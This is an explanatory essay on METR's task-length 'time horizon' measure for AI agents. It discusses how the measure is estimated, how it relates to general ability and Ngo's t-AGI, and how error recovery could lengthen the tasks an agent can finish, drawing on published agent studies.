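# Task length as a measure of how general an AI system is

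## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do a four-hour task?

The time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length means the time a skilled person would need. A system with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person four hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against the release dates of AI models has become famous well outside the field, and some people take the rising line as evidence that AI systems are becoming more generally capable. Whether they are right depends first on what the time horizon measures.

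### How METR arrives at the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, draws on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. If no successful attempt has been timed, a researcher estimates how long one would take.

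These people also had the relevant skills but were new to the particular project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. So a "four-hour task" is one that takes a competent newcomer four hours. If the same ratio applied, someone who already knew the code might finish it in about 15 to 50 minutes.

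Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is an AI model in a loop with tools, so it can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Each model typically gets eight attempts at a task, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to sixteen. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that Kwa and colleagues took over from the theory of educational testing, where it relates a pupil's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. They put task length in the place where that theory has the difficulty of the question. In a simplified form the curve is

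p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which governs how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p comes out at one half, whatever the slope. That is why METR can read the time horizon straight off the curve at 50%.

A system that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks and 80% of the time on one-hour tasks has an h of 4 hours. For p to be 80% at one hour, (1/4)^β must equal 1/4, so β is 1. At sixteen hours, t / h is 4, so p is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. With a slope of 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

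A second system could have the same four-hour horizon and a slope of 2, and it would be a rather different thing to work with:

| Task length | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

Someone assigning one-hour tasks would much prefer the second system, although both have the same 50% time horizon. METR therefore also publishes an 80% time horizon, which would be one hour for the first system and two hours for the second. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, so the first system is closer to the real models.

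The curve fitted to each model's results has only two adjustable numbers, so it can behave oddly. In March 2026 METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and altered them so that the model passed every task shorter than fifteen minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on trivial tasks force the curve to be shallow, which makes it stretch further at the long end. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

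### Common misreadings

A four-hour time horizon means that an AI system can replace four hours of human labour on a task, at a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to think that the system can work by itself for four hours, and METR published a note in January 2026 partly to correct this. When AI systems solve these tasks they are usually much faster than people, so a four-hour task might occupy an agent for a small part of that time. An agent could also run for days on something a person would finish in ten minutes, but that would not lengthen its time horizon.

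The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as over attempts, so a system's chance of completing a particular four-hour task can be much higher or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 passed three machine-learning research problems, each of which would take a person about eight hours, on every attempt, and failed one of the public research tasks in METR's collection on every attempt. The 50% figure is a good estimate for a four-hour task only if you know nothing else about the task. According to the January note, some work, where a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and a 50% horizon gives little information about performance at that level.

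The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the models closest to being a "four-hour system". METR estimated its task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who helped invent the measure wrote in a note that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### The tasks, and the readings so far

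A time horizon is always measured on a particular set of tasks. METR's first suite had 170, from three sources. Sixty-six were tiny software tasks that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from about a minute to about thirty hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. The last seven tasks were the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, which each take about eight hours.

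A program can check whether the agent has succeeded at each of these tasks. They are also self-contained, and none involves discussion with a manager or colleague.

On this suite the best models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes as the same method with more tasks. The new suite has 228 tasks, with 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and as many tiny ones as before. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an outside summary, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite and mostly got values inside the old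 confidence intervals, but the doubling time since 2024 was estimated at 89 days.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that few remained to distinguish between them. In March METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that their human completion times are more often guesses. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced nearly all of that drop to five RE-Bench problems, so the original figure is a rough estimate.

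The doubling time of the horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time too.

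METR enlarged the suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development, and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The article gives the doubling time on the plot before the update as four months, and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models lag on work that calls for judgment. Four months is longer than the 89 days reported in January and much shorter than the seven months in the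 first paper. Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting year, since growth sped up after 2023.

### Ngo's t-AGI

The idea of using time to describe how general an AI system is predates METR's measure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and people still argue about whether particular systems have reached it. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree rather than a single threshold. He defined a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task.

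A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering quick trivia questions, recognising an object in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. At one minute the tasks include answering questions about a short text or video and looking up facts. At one hour they include sitting exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. At one day they include negotiating business deals and reviewing scientific papers, and at one month founding a startup or becoming proficient in a new field. Ngo thought that by one year they include basically everything, since longer projects nearly always break down into parts that can be done without understanding the whole project. In 2023 he judged existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

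This definition limits only the human's time. When a commenter objected that it would be cheating to hold a person to one second and give the machine unlimited time, Ngo answered that this was the whole point of the framework. METR's measure also counts only human time, and Kwa and colleagues name Ngo's proposal among the ideas it follows.

But a four-hour time horizon is far from enough to make a system a four-hour AGI. Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts, while METR's measure requires only that its results pass an automatic check half the time, even if an expert would have done better. The more important difference here is that Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's suite is mostly software and research engineering. A system therefore can't count as a one-hour AGI just by being good at one-hour programming tasks. The interesting claims are about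 general ability, so anyone arguing for them from METR's results has to show that success on long tasks in its suite carries over to most cognitive tasks.

### Length, difficulty and breadth

Length, difficulty and breadth are easy to confuse. Length is how long a task takes a human. Difficulty is how likely a given person or system is to fail at it. Breadth, or generality, is the range of kinds of task that a system does well.

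A short task can be very hard and a long one comparatively easy, as the discussion under Ngo's post showed. A chess grandmaster can look at a position for one second and find a move that would defeat nearly anybody. Summarising a 10,000-page book would take a person a month, but one commenter expected AI systems to manage it soon, if they could not already, while a month of inventing a new kind of laser sensor seemed to him beyond language models. Ngo agreed that AI systems would produce a passable summary early, but thought it would be much longer before they could write one better than an expert's month of work. Difficulty therefore depends on the standard required as well as on the task. METR uses length as a rough stand-in for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than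 going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Breadth is mainly a property of systems. A chess program can be better than every human player and have almost no breadth, while a broad system can have a short horizon on every kind of task. Since a horizon is defined for a collection of tasks, a system has a separate horizon for each kind of task it is tested on. According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons differ by orders of magnitude between domains, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

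A single task can also be broad, in that it draws on many abilities. Founding a startup takes some legal knowledge, some selling and a lot of dealing with people, as well as the skills to make the product. Many startups take no longer to get going than it takes to transcribe a hundred hours of recordings, but transcription needs only one skill.

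## Why would longer tasks call for more general ability?

Since a long task can need only one skill, people who treat a long time horizon as a sign of general ability are relying on an argument about what long tasks usually demand. Different writers supply different pieces of it, and in its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Long tasks whose parts depend on one another demand four abilities on top of the skills for each part: planning, memory of earlier work, self-correction (catching one's own mistakes) and recovery (repairing the damage and getting back on course).
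2. These four abilities are the same whatever the task is about.
3. Current AI systems fail long tasks more for want of these abilities than for want of knowledge.
4. So the length of task that a system can finish tracks its general ability.

If planning software and planning an audit use the same ability, and that ability is what limits AI systems, then a system that can sustain eight hours of programming should also manage eight hours of auditing. It would also need to know enough about auditing, but language models probably do, since they learn from text on nearly every subject. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the best models already beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost.

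Premise 1 has to exclude jobs that can be split into independent pieces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that ran for a million steps by splitting the job up, checking each piece for errors and taking votes on the answers. No part of the system has to keep track of the whole job when it is divided that finely, so a million steps of this kind is poor evidence of planning or memory.

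### The four abilities in one working day

Suppose a retailer with shops in Britain and California wants to know each shop's weekly sales. The task is to build a data pipeline, a chain of programs that reads the files the tills send in every night, removes duplicates, loads the sales into a database and adds them up by week. A competent newcomer would need about eight hours. A program then compares the pipeline's totals with the right answers.

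The first hour is mostly planning. The engineer looks at sample files, decides the order of the stages and keeps an untouched copy of the raw files so that any stage can run again later. The manual for the tills explains that those in California record the time in UTC, the international reference time, instead of local time. This doesn't affect the work yet, so the engineer only has to remember it or write it down. This hour takes little self-correction or recovery. When the script opens last month's folder, the engineer notices the dates and changes one line.

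By hour three, the program that removes duplicates runs without error messages. The tills sometimes send a sale twice, which according to the manual affects under 1% of sales, but the program has deleted 6%. Noticing this takes self-correction, because nothing has visibly failed and nobody asked for the comparison. The program treats any two sales of the same item in the same shop in the same minute as one sale, so when two customers both bought a newspaper, it deleted one of the purchases. To recover, the engineer has to make the program compare receipt numbers instead and rerun the stage from the raw files, which is possible because of a decision made in hour one. The rerun takes forty minutes, so the engineer plans to write the next stage in the meantime. The engineer also has more to remember by now, such as which repairs have failed and why the receipt numbers matter.

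In hour seven every stage runs, but the totals are right for Britain and wrong for California. Sunday evening in California is already Monday in UTC, so the pipeline puts those sales in the wrong week. The repair takes a couple of lines and is no harder than anything in hour one. The hard part is connecting a wrong total to one sentence in a manual read six hours earlier, and being willing to suspect code that has seemed fine since hour two. Planning means trying the repair on a single shop first, because there is time for only one more full rerun. Recovery means changing the dates without undoing the work on receipt numbers, then rerunning everything that depends on the dates.

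An AI agent might finish all this in minutes, but the sentence in the manual would still be dozens of steps back. Agents often have to drop or condense earlier text when it gets too long for the model, and according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a memory that keeps only a selection can lose a constraint that matters later. A summary written partway through the task could easily leave out the sentence about UTC.

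Experiments on agents support parts of this picture. The agents in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) worked in environments with fixed rules and no randomness, so bad luck could not explain their failures. Agents that chose whichever step looked best at the time made shortsighted early choices whose consequences grew, and they rarely recovered. Agents that looked ahead and scored whole courses of action stayed on track much longer and recovered regardless of when the first error occurred. Since better planning also improved recovery, the two may be less separate than the list of four suggests. Agents are also worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere, according to *ReflectPO* (2026). That fits hour three, where the engineer knows what a wrong deletion looks like but still has to think of checking for one.

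The abilities used in the story seem to depend little on shops or databases. A lawyer preparing a case also plans, keeps track of details, and catches and repairs mistakes, which is the intuition behind premise 2. But different abilities can share a name. Seeing that 6% is too many deletions takes judgment about data, while seeing that a witness's dates don't fit takes judgment about testimony, and someone could be good at one and poor at the other. As far as I know, only results from different fields can settle whether "self-correction" is one ability or several.

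### Do AI systems lack these abilities more than knowledge?

Kwa and colleagues gave the best-known statement of premise 3 in the post announcing the time horizon. They wrote that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 63 failed attempts and assigned each one main cause. A GPT-4 model made 31 of the attempts, and o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, made 32. In each group, 24 failures resulted from a poor plan or choice of tools, giving up too early, or repeating an action that had already failed. Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic caused 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, and one failure in each group fitted no category. Repeated failed actions fell from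 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, while premature abandonment rose from 8 to 16.

These counts favour premise 3, but they had no category for missing knowledge, so a plan that failed through ignorance would have counted as a poor plan. A small comparison in the same paper gives more direct evidence about knowledge. AI models attempted the same repairs to METR's own software that had taken contractors so long. The contractors often didn't know the tools and had to ask what a particular program was. The models consistently knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the project. One repair involved writing simple comments in ten files, which took the software's maintainers less than five minutes, but no model managed it in 30 attempts.

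All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1's time horizon was only 39 minutes. Premise 3 is about current systems, so it could stop being true because developers get better at fixing the problem. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the growth in horizons to several causes. Greater reliability and adapting to mistakes belong with the four abilities, but they also named logical reasoning and skill with tools, which help just as much with single steps.

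### Ngo's reasons for expecting length to matter

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the 2023 post that introduced t-AGI, Richard Ngo argued that coherence over time was a very difficult problem, which people still struggle with even though evolution presumably selected hard for it. It had also been a major bottleneck for language models, because the longer an episode runs, the further it drifts from the training data. For example, a model will have seen many tutorials that cover the first hour of a data pipeline, but very few records of the seventh hour of a project with its own particular mistakes. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can't gather as much data. Ngo suspected that existing model designs were bad at long tasks too, but he put little weight on this because he expected fixes.

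Most of these are reasons why it is hard to train a system for long tasks, and they would apply equally to a system that only built data pipelines. Only the point about coherence concerns an ability that could help with every kind of work, so it is the main reason to infer generality from task length.

It also met some resistance in the comments, where one person doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another replied that they had to plan months ahead where to live and hunt. The first commenter answered that a modern expert carrying out a complex plan needs a different kind of coherence, and that humans have had only about 50,000 years to evolve since they became capable of abstract thought. If that's right, the difficulty people have with long projects is little evidence of how hard those projects must be for machines.

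Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed with Ngo about how much training long tasks require. He expected that once systems were really good at all tasks of 2,000 seconds (about half an hour), a bit more scaling and tuning would let them do much longer ones. He thought this explained much of why he and other forecasters disagreed about the computing power needed to train a transformative system. He estimated around 10^29 operations and put their estimate at around 10^36, because they expected systems to need a great deal of practice on long tasks. On his view, a fairly small improvement could take a system from half-hour tasks to week-long ones, and the increase in its time horizon would overstate the growth in its general ability.

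### Why measure length and not expertise?

David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the time-horizon paper, defended task length as a measure of difficulty in episode 47 of AXRP, recorded in September 2025. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that METR times only people who succeed, which hides how hard some tasks are. For example, people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long as people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand, a couple of minutes, yet the equation seems harder.

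Rein said METR wants to take expertise out of the measure. Most benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and AI systems have improved quickly on that scale. Yet systems that could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight, so something other than expertise had to explain the gap. Rein thought that measuring only how long a task takes people who have the skill, however rare that skill is, may come closer to capturing the number of actions the task requires, or what he called agency. He added that he didn't want to over-claim, and that METR had found it difficult to count actions in a useful way.

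He also offered an analogy. In the 1940s, anyone judging by the cost of human labour would have expected multiplying ten-digit numbers to be extremely hard for a machine, but computers soon did it very well. The analogy counts against ranking tasks by time as well as by expertise, since those multiplications also took people a long time. As *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out, AI systems can now find a piece of information in texts that would take most people days to read, but this doesn't show that they can do sustained work.

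METR's suite doesn't entirely remove the need for expertise either. One of its harder tasks is to break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, by finding two files with the same fingerprint. Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on long chains of actions. Most of the difficulty is in knowing which of the published attacks to adapt.

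### How far people take the conclusion

*2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, states the boldest version of premise 4: "Long-horizon agents are functionally AGI". The essay combines premise 3 with the conclusion. It defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, which takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration, meaning hours of work in which the agent makes mistakes and fixes them. In its account, knowledge came with the training behind ChatGPT, reasoning came with o1 in late 2024, and iteration, the last missing piece, came with the coding agents of the weeks before the essay.

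The essay's main example is recruitment, which at least takes the claim outside programming. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, finds that they don't show who is good, switches to conference talks, checks the speakers' social media and ends with one name after 31 minutes. The example illustrates planning and changing course well, but it is a story rather than a test, and the reader never learns whether the candidate was any good. Sequoia admits that agents still lose context and sometimes go confidently down the wrong path.

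Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats length and breadth as separate properties. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published the same month, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. Its listed properties include being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and being able to do tasks on its own that take hours, days or weeks. If either came with the other, he wouldn't need to list both. He does believe they are connected, since he writes that the long-term coherence of AI systems increases as they become more capable. But premise 4 makes the reverse inference, from length to ability.

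Amodei's direction is much easier to argue. Kwa and colleagues point out that if an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, at some success rate, then its time horizon at that rate is infinite. This is true by definition, but the reverse doesn't follow. Still, they think a system with a one-month horizon on software might be significantly general, because abilities in different areas have risen together in the past. This argument is more modest than the four premises because it needs only a correlation.

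They also give a reason why a month in particular might matter. New employees have usually learnt enough about a company to start being useful around the end of their first month, and a system that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job in the same way. For the data pipeline, the engineer only had to learn what was in a manual. A system that can spend a month learning an unfamiliar business and then do good work there could use that ability almost anywhere, including in fields it initially knew little about.

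Steven Byrnes, who raised the example of the laser sensor under Ngo's post, would reply that not every month involves this kind of learning. During his month or two on the sensor, he learned many new concepts that let him see at once what any change to the design would affect. He thought long reading jobs were easier for AI partly because a system can divide up the reading. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once. But he predicted in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that it would become able to do them closer together in time than you would otherwise expect. This is perhaps the most useful form of premise 4, because it can turn out to be wrong.

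### Many skills or one shared capacity?

People often confuse two ideas about why task length should matter. Rein used both in the AXRP interview. When he spoke of agency, he meant one general capacity that long tasks test. Later, when Filan asked whether METR's tasks covered everything that matters, Rein said he hoped a diverse set of tasks would cover a decent part of the necessary skills, so that the results would also be evidence about skills METR hadn't measured.

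On the sampling version, a long task is a demanding test because it calls for many skills and a system must have all of them. If a system has 90% of the skills that a field calls for, and each task needs a random selection of them, the system has a 90% chance of being equipped for a task that needs one skill, a 59% chance for one that needs five (0.9^5) and a 12% chance for one that needs twenty (0.9^20). For a 50% chance at the twenty-skill task, it would need almost 97% of the skills. Real tasks don't draw on skills at random, but a system that regularly finishes varied long tasks still can't have many gaps. This conclusion applies only to the field that the tasks came from.

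On the shared-capacity version, the system may already have every skill the task needs. A long task tests whether it can hold the work together, and this capacity is the same in software as in law. The two versions predict different things:

| Test | Length samples many skills | Length tests one shared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A long task that uses one skill throughout, with each part depending on the last | About as easy as a short one | Harder than a short one |
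| A half-hour task that needs ten skills | Hard | Manageable if the system has the ten skills |
| Training on long programming tasks | Little effect on long bookkeeping tasks | Longer bookkeeping tasks as well |
| Many attempts at the same task | Failures at the same point, where a skill is missing | Failures at different points, including steps that went well on other attempts |

The four premises belong to the shared-capacity version. The sampling version doesn't need premise 3, and would be weakened if that premise were true. A system that can do every part of a task but fails the whole isn't failing because it lacks a skill. Kwa and colleagues' remark about stringing actions together therefore counts against the sampling version. But Claude Opus 4.6's failure on every attempt at the research task looks more like the result of a missing skill than of an unsteady capacity for long work.

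The shared-capacity version would be hard to defend if training on long tasks in one field did not improve performance in others, or if a system had very different horizons in fields that it knew equally well. In its January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use, where the system has to work from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, which it attributed partly to poor perception. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example from when the best systems had horizons of about an hour. On a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best systems a little over 40%.

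A defender can say that a system which can't read the screen never gets the chance to show its capacity for sustained work. I think that is a fair reply, but it means we can use a long horizon in software to judge a system's ability in another field only if we already know that it can do the short tasks there. The result is unsurprising on the sampling version, because METR's tasks were almost entirely text and so hardly sampled perception.

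The shared capacity also may not be a single thing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes among the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and memory that lasts between steps or sessions. The three can vary independently. The software around a model can get it through a long task by summarising as it goes, even if the model can attend to only a little text. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), giving a model room for more text doesn't by itself fix its long-range reasoning. So when a system's horizon grows, the cause may be better note-taking software, which could help with long tasks in every field without making the model itself more capable.

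## How far does recovering from errors extend the tasks a system can finish?

Better error recovery, like better note-taking, can lengthen a system's horizon without adding any knowledge. Some simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of recovery could be. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent has to get through n steps in a row, and each step goes wrong with probability e. The agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, and any error it misses ruins the task. Each step therefore does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r), and the chance of finishing the task is

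(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If one step in a hundred goes wrong, the agent can get this far:

| Share of errors repaired | Steps with an 80% chance of success | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 69 |
| 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

The agent in the bottom row makes mistakes just as often as the one in the top row, but it can finish tasks a hundred times as long. On a 693-step task, the agent in the middle row makes about seven errors and leaves fewer than one unrepaired on average. If every step would take a human the same amount of time, the time horizon grows by the same factors.

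The length of task an agent can finish depends only on e(1 − r), the rate of unrepaired errors. An agent that gets one step in ten wrong and repairs 99% of its errors can finish tasks as long as one that gets one step in a thousand wrong and repairs none. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, METR's horizon already counts the agent's own recovery during a run, so you can't tell the two agents apart by their horizons alone.

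*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the version without error recovery to explain how horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short tests barely move. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks a system can finish about ten times longer.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models errors that can linger before they do any harm. At each step, a run with no error has a 3% chance of picking one up. Once it has an error, it has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step, and it may instead recover. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% do. The simple formula gives almost the same answer for the second case. The agent repairs 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 5/6 of its errors before they do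 lasting harm, and (1 − 0.03/6)^100 is 61%.

If unrepaired errors arrive at a constant rate, an agent's chance of success should fall by the same proportion with every extra hour of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this rule fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, though he had not run a formal comparison. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

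Ord took the fit as a sign that AI agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The illustration makes that inference look weaker, since an agent that repairs 99% of its errors also has a constant half-life, one a hundred times longer than if it repaired none. A constant half-life is evidence that agents don't get better or worse at avoiding lasting damage as a task goes on, but not evidence about how many of their errors they repair.

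### When repairs cost too much

So far the repairs have been free. Now suppose that the agent catches every error, but that each repair takes c further steps, and those steps can go wrong too. In a task of n steps there are about en errors, and repairing them takes ecn steps. Those steps contain errors of their own, which take another (ec)²n steps to repair, and so on. The average total is

n(1 + ec + (ec)² + …) = n / (1 − ec)

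With e at 1% again, the total work depends on the cost of a repair like this:

| Steps per repair | Total work, as a multiple of the original task |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 100 or more | No limit |

Each step creates ec steps of repair work on average. If ec is below one, each round of repairs is smaller on average than the one before, and the work eventually runs out. When ec reaches one, the agent creates repair work as fast as it completes it, and the average total has no limit. A programmer whose bug fixes each introduce one new bug on average is at this threshold.

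The error rate now matters separately from the share of errors repaired. The careless agent that gets one step in ten wrong reaches the threshold when a repair takes ten steps, while an agent that gets one step in a thousand wrong stays below it even when a repair takes several hundred. For an agent whose repairs take 90 steps, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the total work from 10 times the original task to 1.8 times.

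If an agent misses some of its errors, longer repairs make it less likely to finish a task, because every repair step is another chance to make an error that it doesn't catch. At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors without taking extra steps has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. That length falls to about 570 steps if each repair takes 20 steps, and to about 207 if each takes 90.

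### How much do real agents repair?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using desktop software and websites. Two AI models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. Agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. By the formula, recovery at these rates would make the 50% length 2.2 times as long for desktop tasks and 1.5 times as long for web tasks as it would be with no recovery.

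The gap between desktop and web tasks is weak evidence of how the two kinds of work differ, because the web recordings came from a different AI model and had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence of repairs. Comparing models on the same desktop tasks is fairer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%, which by the formula makes the task length about 1.6 times as great. This gain is useful but far from tenfold, and no model in the study was close to repairing 90% of its errors.

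The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, far below the threshold for an agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong. But the threshold applies to the average, which a few long repairs can raise a lot. The longest repair took 78 steps, and if one repair in ten took that long while the rest took two steps, the average would be almost ten. These figures also leave out the errors that agents never managed to repair, which probably took up more steps.

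*ASIWorld* (2026) provides a more extreme case, from a simulated world in which agents have to survive. Most agents eventually recovered when the environment signaled that something was wrong, but often after much trial and error. One model, mimo-v2.6-pro, was rejected 468 times for choosing an invalid site before it succeeded with seven commands, or about 67 rejections for each success.

Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was no better than repairing none, which fits the formula's rule that a task fails if a single error is missed. But about a fifth of the runs with unrepaired errors succeeded, so some errors must be harmless. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of the pattern too, since agents are more likely both to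 repair their errors and to finish when a task is easy.

### Where the illustration goes wrong

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can notice and undo them. Each assumption fails to some extent in practice.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent. They gave AI models a list of words with a number for each, named one or more words at every turn, and asked for a running total of the numbers. Then they put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected. Repairs can also get harder after a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for an agent built on GPT-4, which eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits to code, but with only 57.2% after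 one edit had failed.

Dependence between errors can also lengthen the tasks that a system can finish. If the same number of errors is concentrated in a few bad runs, more runs have no errors, so more succeed than the formula predicts.

The most important assumption is probably that agents can notice their errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines 619 failures by agents working across several computer applications. The median error became explicit 17 steps after the agent made it. In 60% of the 602 failures where the error became explicit at all, it did so only at the final step.

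The later an agent discovers an error, the more work it takes to repair. If the agent has to redo everything since the error and each repair takes 17 steps, an error rate of 1% raises the total work to 1.2 times the original, and an error rate of 6% puts the agent past the threshold. If the only check comes at the end and the agent has to start again after any error, the average number of attempts at an error rate of 1% doubles with every 69 steps in the task. A 69-step task takes two attempts and a 690-step task takes about a thousand, even though the check catches every error.

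Agents can fail to recover from an error even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but the agent acted on it in only seven of those. An AI model labelled the runs. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time, but nobody checked its judgments about the evidence in the same way. The paper covers only failed runs, so it can't show what share of errors agents repair overall.

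Some errors are hard to undo even after an agent notices them. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. None of those runs had serious consequences outside the test, which are even harder to reverse because an agent can't, for example, unsend a message. Retrying can also cause new damage, such as charging a customer twice. On UndoBench, a benchmark the same paper cites, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated a completed action in 53% of trials.

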